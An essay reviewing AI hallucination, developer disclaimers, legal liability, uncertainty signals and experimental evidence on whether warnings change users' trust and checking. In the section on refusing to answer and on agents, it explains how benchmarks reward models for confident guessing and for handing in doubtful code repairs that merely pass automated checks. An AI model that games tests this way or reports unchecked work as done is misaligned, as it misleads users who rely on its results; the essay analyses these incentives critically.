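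Philosophers usually class a hedged statement as a conjecture or some other act weaker than assertion, but van Elswyk argues in *Hedged testimony* that the speaker is still responsible for it. A person who says that rice "probably" keeps for four days needs evidence that makes this probable, though not enough to know it. The listener is entitled to believe only that the rice will probably keep that long. Speakers therefore cannot reduce their responsibility by hedging and still give listeners equally good grounds for belief. This is a more precise form of the complaint that developers want people both to believe their products and to excuse them.

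Unlike a hedge of this kind, the general warning beneath a chat box conveys something about the model without qualifying any particular statement. Van Elswyk distinguishes hedges from prefaces such as "Don't hold me to this", which speakers use to try to reduce blame without indicating how well they know the particular thing. The economist Joshua Gans, in *what is the optimal level of hallucination*, reads AI developers' warnings as "don't blame us" and contrasts them with his own books, whose occasional mistakes he doesn't disown.

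A caveat within an answer, such as "probably", is a real hedge, and it would reduce what the developer is responsible for if it matched the strength of the evidence. But a developer could abuse such caveats by having the model hedge everything, including claims the evidence firmly supports. Van Elswyk writes of people who do this that "the speaker's strategic gain is the hearer's epistemic loss."

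These arguments assume that someone is speaking when a chatbot produces text. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that an entity can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing the world and others can sanction it for errors. A model trained for correctness may meet the first condition, but it fails the second because losing credibility is not bad for it. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) also concludes that present models cannot assert, because asserting takes a kind of respect for the listener that they lack. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, regards conversation with a chatbot as make-believe.

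Perhaps the company asserts things through the model. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, discuss the philosopher Philip Nickel's example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. The girl speaks, but her father is responsible for the request. Williams and Bayne object that an ordinary chatbot conversation has no obvious equivalent of the father. They make an exception for cases where an organisation has endorsed the outputs in advance, as when a police department lets a system issue its traffic fines. In its disclaimers, OpenAI explicitly refuses to endorse outputs in this way. Williams and Bayne prefer to call chatbots "proto-asserters", which, like toddlers, have some of the capacities that assertion requires. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, also denies that treating chatbots as proxies settles who is responsible, and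 argues that either chatbots don't speak at all or we need a broader notion of responsibility.

Arguing that nobody asserted a model's output helps a developer less than it might hope. The maker of a defective thermometer can be liable even though a thermometer asserts nothing. Whether anyone asserted the output matters mainly when a legal claim depends on the company having said something, as in defamation, and even then the reader's understanding matters most.

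### What liability would cost

Schneier and Sanders concede that companies might be unable to run AI lawyers or doctors at a profit if they had to answer for what those products say. "We're OK with this outcome," they write. That will not satisfy someone who can't afford a lawyer and would be better off with an adviser that is right nine times in ten than with none. Their estimate that Google produces 16,000 erroneous summaries a second shares a weakness with the New York Times's figure, because both assume that every search produces an Overview. They also accept that most of the errors are harmless.

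A narrower rule would meet much of this objection. The legal paper *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that a model's creator should be liable for defamation that results from a defective design, meaning that a better design was available at the time. The New York University clinic suggested a similar rule in the Walters case. Bhardwaj likewise wants companies to answer for "foreseeable harms" and denies that this is hostile to innovation.

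Liability might also make models refuse too many questions, as Grünecker fears for search summaries. Suppose a correct answer to a medical question is worth $50 to the user, a wrong one costs the user $1,000, and the model is wrong 1% of the time. The user gains $39.50 on average from asking. A developer liable for wrong answers would expect to pay $10 per question, and if it earned only a few cents per answer, it would have the model refuse. A rule based on defective design would weaken this incentive but not remove it, because a plaintiff could argue that the model should have been designed to refuse. Schneier and Sanders do not address this problem, which remains a serious objection to their view.

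They don't discuss small firms either. Google could pay damages that would close a start-up. The lawyers writing in Business Times advise businesses that buy a model from a vendor to demand accuracy guarantees and compensation for losses caused by hallucinations. A corner shop is unlikely to win such terms from a large developer, and *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* notes that OpenAI does not indemnify customers for its beta services. Exempting small firms would help them but harm the plumber, who loses the same job whether the false accusation comes from a start-up or from Google.

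The weakest objection to this view is that human advisers also make mistakes. The law holds them responsible for some of those mistakes, so human error is no reason to exempt AI. But the comparison supports less than Schneier and Sanders suggest. They say that a doctor who gave dangerously wrong advice would be liable for malpractice, but a doctor who takes proper care and still misses a rare disease is not ordinarily liable. To treat developers the same way, courts would need a standard of proper care for a general-purpose model. Schneier and Sanders offer only the hope that Google will invest until errors like the one about MacIsaac are "exceedingly rare".

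## The case for telling users which answers to check

Google prints the same notice under correct and incorrect AI Overviews, so the notice can't help readers tell them apart. Many researchers who study how people use AI regard this as the main flaw of general warnings. They want developers to mark the answers most likely to be wrong and make them easy to check. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) points out that users often accept wrong answers uncritically despite such warnings.

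Suppose 9% of a model's answers are wrong, as in Oumi's test of Google, and the developer flags 80% of the wrong answers and, by mistake, 10% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 72 wrong and 91 right answers are flagged. About 44% of the flagged answers are then wrong, compared with about 2% of the unflagged ones. A user who checks only the flagged answers has 163 to check instead of 1,000, and those include most of the errors.

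The proposal works only if developers can tell which answers are doubtful and users respond sensibly to the signal. Some evidence suggests that developers can. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites research in which larger models estimated their own chances of being right reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Chatbot answers are longer and less structured, and Villavicencio and colleagues note that models often express high confidence in wrong answers. Most of the experiments examine how users respond to the signal.

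### Saying "I'm not sure"

The simplest signal is a caveat in the answer that appears only when the model is unsure. People react strongly to such wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on a model's answer, depending on the phrase that introduced it. They relied on it 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences between similar phrases mean little.

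Hedges also helped people in an earlier, more realistic experiment that Villavicencio and colleagues cite. The phrase "I'm not sure, but" reduced reliance on wrong answers, while impersonal wording worked less well. The 404 participants answered eight medical questions, and most participants used a search chatbot that was wrong on half the questions. People who saw plain answers got 64% of the questions right, and people who saw first-person hedges got 73%. But a group without the chatbot, nearly all of whom searched the web, got 74%, so the hedges did little more than undo the harm from a very unreliable chatbot. The hedges also made people less willing to use the chatbot, which gives developers a commercial reason to leave them out.

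In a more recent study, Villavicencio and colleagues tested numbers instead of words. They gave 192 American graduates eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group of 48 saw a bar beside each answer showing the model's estimate of its uncertainty, and another group of 48 saw only the answers. The bar made participants slightly less confident in their own answers, but it did not significantly change how often they agreed with the model or how many questions they got right. The researchers suspect that overconfident estimates were partly to blame.

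The rest of an answer can also weaken a caveat. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that people's confidence in an answer varied with how strongly it was hedged, but also that longer explanations made them more confident. A developer's hedge may therefore have less effect on three fluent paragraphs than on a single sentence.

### Highlighting doubtful words

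A hedge at the top of a long answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. An alternative is to colour individual words. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and it assigns a probability to each possible next token. For a second group in their experiment, Villavicencio and colleagues averaged the logarithms of these probabilities over the fragments of each word and turned the result into a score:

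uncertainty = 1 − e^(average log probability).

If a word has three fragments with log probabilities of −0.1, −0.5 and −0.3, the average is −0.3 and the uncertainty is about 26%. More uncertain words have a darker red background.

This score measures how unpredictable a word was, not whether the claim is true. A word can score high because "doctor" and "physician" were about equally likely, even though the choice between them is harmless. A popular misconception can score low because it appeared so often in the model's training data. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) warn in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* that readers have to know this to interpret the colours.

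The highlighting had the opposite of its intended effect. Participants who saw it agreed with the model on 73% of questions, compared with 67% for those who saw plain answers, and they were no more accurate. They may have assumed that unshaded words were reliable, though the experiment did not test this. Earlier results were mixed. Bo and colleagues cite research in which highlighting reduced overreliance when people used a chatbot for search, but in their own experiment with 400 people, it affected reliance the least of the three designs they tried.

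Another group saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty score. They opened the answer's links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw plain answers, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside help. However, it reduced independent checking without making people measurably more accurate or faster.

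### Explanations and links

A developer can also help users check an answer by giving reasons for it or linking to sources. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two. The researchers gave 308 Americans eight yes-or-no questions each, such as whether Brazil has more than two-thirds of South America's population. A fictional model called Theta answered half of them correctly. Each answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both. The explanations came from ChatGPT and the links from the search engine Perplexity.

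| What came with the answer | Participants who agreed when Theta was right | Participants who agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether or not it was right. Links made them more likely to agree with its correct answers and less likely to agree with its wrong ones, which is what a good signal should do. (Agreement with bare wrong answers was so high because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong unaided.)

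Some explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the Brazil example, Theta answered yes but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at roughly half. Participants agreed with 70% of wrong answers with inconsistent explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight such contradictions. This might work better than highlighting improbable words, because a contradiction is direct evidence that something in the answer is false.

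Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this gap may reflect differences between the two groups.

Links can also make an answer seem more reliable than it is. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding links raised people's confidence in their final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale. Some participants wrote that the presence of sources alone made an answer more credible. The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that bad links could make reliance worse, and Oumi found that Google's links often fail to support the text above them.

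Catching more errors can also mean accepting fewer good answers. Adding an explanation to the links helped people when Theta was right and hurt them when it was wrong. Based on the figures in the table, the explanation is worth adding if the model is right more than about 57% of the time. With a model that is right 91% of the time, people would answer about 75% of questions correctly with both features and 70% with links alone, but someone who accepted every answer would get 91%. This is a rough extrapolation, because people might behave differently with a better model and easier questions. It still illustrates a serious problem with making users more sceptical. If they can't tell good answers from bad, they will mostly reject good ones when the model is usually right.

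### Showing the relevant passage

A link leaves the user to find the right sentence in a long page. A developer can show the relevant passage instead. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, tested this by asking 162 participants to each judge 15 AI-generated statements about three articles on wildlife conservation, on details such as which technology the researchers had used. On average, 30% of the statements were wrong. A third of the participants received the whole article, a third received the three paragraphs that best matched the statement, and a third received an explanation written by a language model.

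| Help given | Average time per statement | Judgements that were correct | Statements accepted | Wrong statements caught (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% |
| Model's explanation | 25 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 41% |

The last column follows from the two before it, assuming exactly 30% of the statements were wrong. It shows that people with the explanation caught only about two in five errors, although the differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant. They did well overall because they accepted nearly all the correct statements. They also trusted the AI behind the statements more than the other groups did.

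For checking simple facts, passages seem to work better than the whole article or an explanation. If a person's time is worth a dollar a minute and 9% of answers are wrong, checking an answer against passages is worthwhile when about $8 is at stake, compared with about $12 for either alternative. For statements that summarised several parts of an article, people with the whole text were the most accurate, though not significantly more so than people with passages. A three-paragraph selection can easily leave out something that matters to a summary.

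The result for explanations has a caveat, because Irons and colleagues instructed the model to justify every statement, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. The model sometimes objected to a wrong statement anyway. A model instructed to look for errors might help people find more of them. The researchers also mention research in which explanations giving the case for and against a claim reduced overreliance without eliminating it.

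### Describing where a model fails

Some of a model's weaknesses follow a pattern that its developer can find by testing and describe to users. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested such descriptions with 225 people, who had to spot fake hotel reviews, label satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, some with a simulated AI, and some with the same AI plus a note on the kinds of item it handled badly, for example that it was 20% accurate for "this type of instance".

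Everyone who used the AI was told it was 90% accurate. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items but on only three of ten from two weak categories, or 73% overall. The notes appeared on those ten items. In one bird category, which covered two similar woodpeckers, people who used the AI did worse than people working alone because they trusted its wrong labels. The notes brought the AI users' accuracy back up. In the review task, the notes didn't help with the items they appeared on. Participants knew the AI was probably wrong about very short reviews, but they couldn't judge those reviews any better themselves.

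Overall, people with the AI and the notes did better than people working alone on the review and bird tasks. They did not do significantly better than people with the AI and no notes on any task, so the experiment supports failure descriptions less strongly than its main result suggests. With about 25 people per group, it could also have missed a modest benefit. On satellite images, unaided participants were already about 90% accurate and had little room to improve. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of later work, still calls the evidence for this kind of targeted cue promising but limited.

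Critics who want developers to answer for errors will ask why a company doesn't fix a weakness it knows about. Cabrera and colleagues reply that retraining takes expensive data and can break something else, so describing the weakness can protect users in the meantime. This is a good defence of a temporary notice, but it is less convincing when the notice stays up for years or the developer could fix the weakness cheaply.

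Cabrera and colleagues also recommend describing only failures that are common or serious, because people stop reading alerts that appear all the time. A chatbot that covers medicine, tax law and plumbing has far more weak spots than a bird classifier, so its developer would have to choose which ones to mention.

### Making people stop and think

People may form a view as soon as they see an answer and read the evidence only to confirm it. Interface designers can delay the answer or ask users to commit to their own answer first. Researchers call these techniques *cognitive forcing functions*.

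Bo and colleagues had 400 participants answer difficult questions from the American law school admission test and estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar. Participants answered once alone, then read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. For one group, the advice gave the reasoning but not the answer. This group was better at sticking to their own judgement when they should, but took significantly longer. Across the experiment's designs, people mostly relied less on bad advice by relying less on advice in general, so they also lost some of the benefit of good advice.

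*VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot for food scientists that shows the evidence before the answer. In an early study with an ordinary chat window, five people tended to anchor on the answer and trust the tables of evidence beside it too readily. Six people with food-science experience then used the new version, and some traced mistakes back to the data. With so few participants and no comparison group, the study cannot establish how much delaying the answer helped. It also showed that users had no way to notice that a fact was missing from the evidence if they didn't already know it, a limit that applies to every method discussed here.

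### Refusing to answer

The clearest signal a model can give is to say it doesn't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper mostly by OpenAI researchers, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why models so often guess instead. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Some of the guessing starts in *pretraining*, when a model learns from a huge body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. Kalai and colleagues argue that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Developers could then train it to admit ignorance, but most of the tests they use to compare models discourage this by giving one point for a correct answer and nothing for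 either a wrong answer or "I don't know".

A model that knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions and has a one-in-five chance of guessing each of the others correctly will, on average, score 76 and give 24 wrong answers if it guesses. If it declines to guess, it will score 70 and give no wrong answers. Guessing earns the higher score even though it is more dangerous. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit at best.

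They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold t and that a wrong answer should cost t / (1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right then expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer costs one point, so the guessing model falls to 52 and the cautious one stays at 70. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points and the guessing model ends up at −140. (At 75% the formula gives a penalty of three points, although the paper prints two.)

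The right threshold depends on the stakes. In the earlier medical example, where a correct answer gains $50 and a wrong one loses $1,000, the model should answer only when it is more than about 95% sure. In a pub quiz, where a wrong answer does little harm, it can guess. Kalai and colleagues concede that no general test can set penalties to match the harm in each case, so they propose stating the threshold in the test's instructions. A product could work similarly, with users who know the stakes telling the model how sure it has to be.

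Changing the tests would remove only one of the reasons models guess. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so developers who train on those ratings also reward confidence. Customers may prefer confident answers too. A model that declined to answer a third of questions would make fewer mistakes but might lose users to a competitor that answered more.

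Some theorists doubt that better incentives could eliminate hallucination. The *SHS* paper cites a proof that no language model can avoid it on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, as long as refusals don't count as errors. The two results are compatible if the proof requires the model to answer every input. Users need to know how many useful answers they would lose in exchange for a lower error rate. Kalai and colleagues did not measure this, because their paper analyses incentives and does not train a model under the new scoring.

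### When the model acts for hours

In all these experiments, a person reads one answer at a time. An *agent* is a model that carries out a task in many steps, such as searching, editing files or buying things, often without anyone watching. When Microsoft and Anthropic tell users to check output before relying on it, they assume that a person will see the output before anything is done with it, but when an agent books a flight, the customer reads about it only afterwards.

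Long tasks also give errors more chances. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, 100 steps all succeed only about 37% of the time. Some agents improve these odds by correcting their own mistakes, but an early mistake that goes unnoticed can affect everything after it. Even VArify, which only answers questions, rewrites the question, splits it into smaller ones, looks up each and combines the results. Lee and colleagues describe how each step can fail and the answer still be plausible.

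Few users could review all of an agent's work. If an agent spent an afternoon filling a table with 300 facts from published articles, a user working at the speed of Irons and colleagues' participants would need nearly four hours to check every entry against its article, or almost three to check against retrieved passages. Either check could easily take longer than the agent took to fill the table. Users would probably also catch a smaller share of errors than the participants did, because their attention would drift during long runs of correct entries. In the experiment, nearly a third of the statements were wrong.

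Checking a random sample is more realistic, but it measures the accuracy of the table as a whole, not of any particular entry. A user could check 30 of the 300 entries in under half an hour. If 25 of the 300 were wrong, there would be about a 6% chance that the sample included none of them. Finding no errors in the sample is good evidence that the agent did not fail badly, but it does little to confirm the one figure the user cares about.

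Sampling also doesn't help with actions that are hard to reverse. An agent can ask for approval before it pays an invoice or deletes a folder, which forces the user to pause where an error would do the most harm. But if it asks 200 times in an afternoon and only two requests matter, the user will probably start approving them without reading them, as Cabrera and colleagues' point about constant alerts implies. A developer could require approval only for steps that the user cannot undo, and keep a record of the others with the source for each claim.

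An agent that stops and reports that it is stuck can save its user a lot of checking, but the standard tests discourage this kind of candour too. SWE-bench, which tests models on repairing real software, was one of the nine that gave no credit for "I don't know". It grades a repair by whether the software then passes a set of automated checks, so handing in a doubtful repair can raise a model's score but can't lower it. In real use, a model that does the same leaves the user to find out whether the repair works.

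## Whether general warnings change trust and checking

The argument that warnings give users fair notice is most convincing if reading "ChatGPT can make mistakes" makes people more careful. Critics expect the warning to change very little, and researchers who want developers to flag doubtful answers expect those flags to do more. Only a few experiments have tested general warnings directly. Most found no effect, but they were small or measured something other than whether users check answers, so a modest effect is still possible.

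### From seeing a warning to checking an answer

A warning beneath a chat box prevents a mistake only if the user notices it, understands it, decides that it applies to the answer on the screen, and acts on it. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, summarises earlier research on warnings in much the same terms. Blanchard and colleagues point out that even a user who checks an answer may not find the error.

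A warning can protect few users even if most notice it, because some are lost at each later step. Suppose that 80% of users notice the warning, 90% of those understand it, half of those think it applies to the answer in front of them, and 30% of those check. Only about 11% of all users then check, and if a check catches an error 80% of the time, the warning protects fewer than 9% of users. Making the warning so large that everyone noticed it would raise that only to about 11%, because most users would still not think it applied to their answer or would not check.

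"Can make mistakes" is easy to understand. Relevance is probably the harder step for a notice that never changes.

How often people notice a label varies a lot with its design. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), researchers added a small sponsorship label to a chatbot's answers, modelled on the one in Google's search results, and 31 of 60 participants noticed or clicked it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 483 of 494 people remembered a label that identified the chatbot as AI before the conversation began.

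However, 29.5% of a control group that saw no AI label also said they remembered one. People may expect chatbots to carry such labels and mistake the expectation for a memory. This hardly matters when 98% remember the label, but it would matter for a less conspicuous notice. If 60% of users said they had seen the notice, and 29.5% of those who missed it would have said so anyway, only about 43% would have noticed it.

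### Habituation

*Habituation* means ceasing to notice a message because it appears repeatedly. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes an experiment that used brain scans to measure people's responses to computer security warnings. The response was weaker at the second showing and kept falling with each repetition. It fell more for security warnings than for ordinary software. Other research found that attention recovers after people go some time without seeing the warning.

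Chatbot users never get that break, because the warning stays on the screen. Someone who asks ChatGPT ten questions a day sees it more than 3,600 times a year. People who learn to ignore warnings in one program may also ignore similar ones elsewhere, so users who see the near-identical warnings in Gemini and Copilot could learn to ignore both sooner.

But people can stop noticing a warning and still remember its message, and the brain scans measured only attention. A user who learned long ago that ChatGPT makes things up might check a tax answer without looking at the warning.

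Most participants already know that AI makes mistakes, so researchers who show a warning to half of them are testing the effect of one more reminder. Even if that reminder has no effect, earlier warnings may still have taught some of them that AI makes mistakes.

Learned dependency may be a more serious problem than habituation to the warning. *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption* uses this term for habitual reliance that grows as people find an AI system convenient and put less effort into evaluating its answers. A general warning would then have to counteract the user's growing experience of getting useful answers, while the warning itself stays the same.

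### The trial of ChatGPT's own warning

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the exact words OpenAI uses. They gave 186 fourth-year medical students three written cases, each designed to fit two diagnoses, and asked them to choose one diagnosis for each case. The researchers then showed them feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis. A randomly chosen group also saw a prominent notice that read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The students could then change their diagnosis.

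Students changed it 15.3% of the time without the warning and 15.9% with the warning. The estimated odds of changing it were 9% higher with the warning (odds ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59).

That interval is very wide. Starting from 15.3%, it corresponds to a range of roughly 8% to 32%, so the results are consistent with the warning having either halved or doubled the rate at which students gave way to ChatGPT. The students made 558 decisions and changed their minds in fewer than 90 of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 15.3% to 10%, a trial would need about 610 independent decisions in each group, more than twice as many as this one had.

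Another problem is that even without a warning, the students rejected ChatGPT's advice about 85% of the time. On a scale where 0 means ignoring advice and 1 means adopting it, they averaged 0.15, half the average of 0.30 in earlier research on advice. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students already trusted ChatGPT so little that a warning could hardly lower their trust. If so, the result is weak evidence of how a warning affects users who believe most of what ChatGPT tells them.

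The trial's outcome was whether students changed their minds. This also doesn't measure overreliance, because both diagnoses fitted each case and a student who switched was not necessarily making a mistake. The trial didn't measure checking either, although the notice includes an instruction to check.

The one hint of an effect came from students who kept their original diagnosis. Among them, 60% of those who had seen the warning explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those who had not. The difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). If it is real, the warning made some students think harder without changing their decisions. "Warnings fail" is therefore too strong a title. The trial found no sign that the warning works on sceptical medical students, but it ruled out only very large effects.

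### A reminder to verify

Bo and colleagues got a more encouraging result when people answered law school test questions and estimated the contents of jars in the experiment. For one group of 100 people, they added the same sentence to every piece of GPT-4o's advice, asking the reader to "verify this information" and adapt it to their own problem. Half of the advice on the test questions was wrong.

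| Outcome when the advice differed from the participant's first answer | No reminder | Reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions: followed good advice | 66% | 71% |
| Test questions: rejected bad advice | 44% | 56% |
| Jar estimates: followed good advice | 80% | 74% |
| Jar estimates: rejected bad advice | 39% | 47% |

(For the jars, "followed" means that people moved more than halfway towards the model's number.)

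On the test questions, people with the reminder seemed better at telling good advice from bad. Bo and colleagues divided the rate at which people followed good advice by the rate at which they followed bad advice, and this ratio rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). The reminder was the only one of their three designs to improve the ratio significantly. People also gained less confidence from following bad advice than good advice, as they should. On the jar estimates, the reminder group followed less advice of both kinds, and the ratio barely changed.

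The improvement could be luck. The study tested three designs on two tasks, and even if the designs did nothing, at least one of six independent tests would come out significant about a quarter of the time. The reminder also didn't significantly raise the share of questions that people got right in the end.

The sentence probably had advantages over the line beneath a real chat box. It was part of the advice, so it was hard to miss, and it gave a reason, namely that the model might not know the reader's situation. Participants had also worked out their own answer first, while many chatbot users ask because they don't have one. Because the researchers asked participants not to use outside sources, participants could verify the advice only by thinking about it again.

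Bo and colleagues warn that the effect may fade as people get used to the message. They suggest varying where it appears in the conversation or showing it only where errors are common, which would make it close to an answer-specific signal. They also cite another positive finding, from classroom research in which a fixed disclaimer reduced students' reliance on wrong guidance from a chatbot.

### Less trust, same reliance

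*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) measured belief in a misleading article. The researchers had ChatGPT write a one-sided case for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. They divided 603 Americans into six groups, and one group read the article followed by ChatGPT's actual warning. Participants then rated, from 0 to 10, their agreement with seven statements about the economics and eight about trusting AI-generated text.

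The warning did not significantly change either score. The researchers calculated that the data on agreement with the article were 5.8 times as likely if the warning had no effect as if it had one, which is moderate evidence that it doesn't work. This is more informative than the medical students' result, where the data could hardly distinguish no effect from a large one. For trust, the ratio was only 1.6, so it remains unclear whether the warning has an effect.

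Another group read a 174-word warning before the article, which said that AI systems pick up human biases and sometimes make false statements. The warning lowered their general trust in AI text, but the article influenced them as much as it influenced people who had read no warning. Spearing and colleagues suspect that readers became warier of ChatGPT but didn't know enough economics to see what was wrong with the argument.

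A second experiment, with 620 people, supports this explanation. A 77-word correction that criticised the article's specific claims reduced the article's influence. When people also read a general passage about AI's failings, the researchers could no longer detect any influence. General warnings may therefore prepare people to accept a specific correction, although chatbot users who get a wrong answer seldom receive one. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* describes a similar pattern in research on misleading media, where warnings seldom eliminate the influence of false content and sometimes make people more sceptical in general.

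Reading an essay with ChatGPT's name on it differs considerably from asking a chatbot a question. Whether tax cuts help everyone is also partly a matter of opinion, and people may hold opinions more firmly than beliefs about facts such as dates or doses. As in the medical trial, nobody recorded whether participants looked anything up.

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tried a much stronger warning. In four experiments, a total of 131 participants sorted images, for example into real photographs and AI-generated ones, with advice from a simulated AI that became less accurate partway through. The researchers told some participants to remain sceptical and review each piece of advice. These participants did no better than the others, and the results suggest that they did worse. The instruction also made no difference to how much they said they trusted the AI. They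 could review the advice only by looking at the image again, which they would have done anyway.

In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to reach the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, and people who knew more about chatbots were more likely to. But these are correlations, and sceptical people may already have knowledge that a warning doesn't supply, even if it lowers trust. Knowledge doesn't fully protect people either. NEJM Clinician reports a trial in which physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training diagnosed less well when ChatGPT's suggestions contained errors.

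### Three studies behind one verdict

Blanchard and colleagues conclude in their 2026 review that general warnings show the "weakest and most mixed effects" of the methods they examined. This is discouraging, because such warnings are among the easiest things for companies to add to a product.

The verdict rests on very little evidence, though. The review lists 18 studies, but only three tested a general warning: the medical students' trial, the experiment with test questions and jars, and the one with the economics article. The review interprets these results usefully but adds no new ones. The reviewers classify all three studies as measuring reliance and none as measuring verification. Blanchard and colleagues complain that researchers across the field often try to make people more sceptical or get them to check, and then record only the final decision.

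A person's final decision doesn't show whether a warning led them to check the answer. One person may see the warning, search for five minutes, find nothing useful and accept the wrong answer, while another may ignore the warning and reject the same answer on a hunch. Researchers who recorded only decisions would count the warning as a failure in the first case and could credit it in the second.

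### Whether a warning can raise trust

A warning might even backfire by increasing trust, if users take it as a sign of honesty. Todkar calls this a "transparency paradox". The idea is plausible, since people often think better of an adviser who admits to mistakes, but the evidence for it is thin.

In the experiment, 52 people gave 378 ratings of short texts about finance, health and AI. Each text had no disclaimer, a small one at the end, a bold one at the end, or a banner at the top. On a five-point scale, participants rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.12 with no disclaimer, 3.23 with the small one, 3.40 with the bold one and 3.26 with the banner. The differences were not statistically significant.

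People who had seen no disclaimer said it influenced them about as much as everyone else did, so the question can't have measured the disclaimer's influence alone. Todkar interprets the low scores for banners on the AI texts (3.11, compared with 3.12 with no disclaimer) as a sign that people overlook them, but participants could also have given these scores because they didn't know how to answer the question.

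The evidence for the transparency paradox comes from comments that participants wrote at the end. One said that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased their confidence in it. Such comments show that some people reason this way, but not how many, or whether they outnumber those who become more cautious. The texts participants read were also about AI systems in general, not answers to their own questions. The paradox is best treated as a hypothesis. A proper test would randomly assign people to see the disclaimer or not, then compare their trust. Spearing and colleagues did roughly that with ChatGPT's disclaimer and found no significant change in either direction.

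### What people say they do

Surveys suggest that most people already know what general warnings tell them, that AI makes mistakes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of a representative sample of 1,503 Americans. In that survey, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said it never does. People who used AI were about as aware of its mistakes as people who didn't.

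The researchers also asked an open question about whether, why and how people check the results. Of 890 people who gave a relevant answer, about 75% said they check at least sometimes, and 13% said they always do. But only a quarter described comparing the answer with another source. Others read the answer through for tone or relevance, or just wrote "yes". Some (11%) said they check when something looks suspicious or contradicts what they know, which catches absurd answers but misses the plausible ones that make hallucinations dangerous.

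People who didn't check gave both sensible and lazy reasons. Some used AI only for things that didn't matter. Others said checking used up the time they had hoped to save. A few had checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the answers, as learned dependency would predict.

Kelley and colleagues then showed people sample notices and let them highlight the words they found helpful or unhelpful. People who approved of "AI can make mistakes" outnumbered those who disapproved by only 1.5 to one, compared with four to one for "Verify the results". Some blunter phrases about AI getting things wrong drew more disapproval than approval. The researchers advise companies to avoid vague, repeated warnings and to give practical instructions for checking.

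Three of the five authors work at Google, and the other two work at the research arm of the Ad Council, an American non-profit that produces public-service advertising. Google sells AI products, so it has an obvious interest in reminding customers of errors less often. The paper also recommends telling people that the models are improving, which also suits Google. These interests don't make the data wrong, and Google gains less obviously from advice to double-check, which draws attention to the work users have to do.

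The larger problem is that people marked the phrases they liked, and nobody measured whether those phrases made anyone check. People can ignore a notice they find pleasant and act on one that annoys them, as drivers do when a chime gets them to buckle up. The respondents' requests may be a better guide. Several wanted to know how often AI is wrong, which topics it handles reliably, and how to check an answer quickly, none of which a general warning covers.

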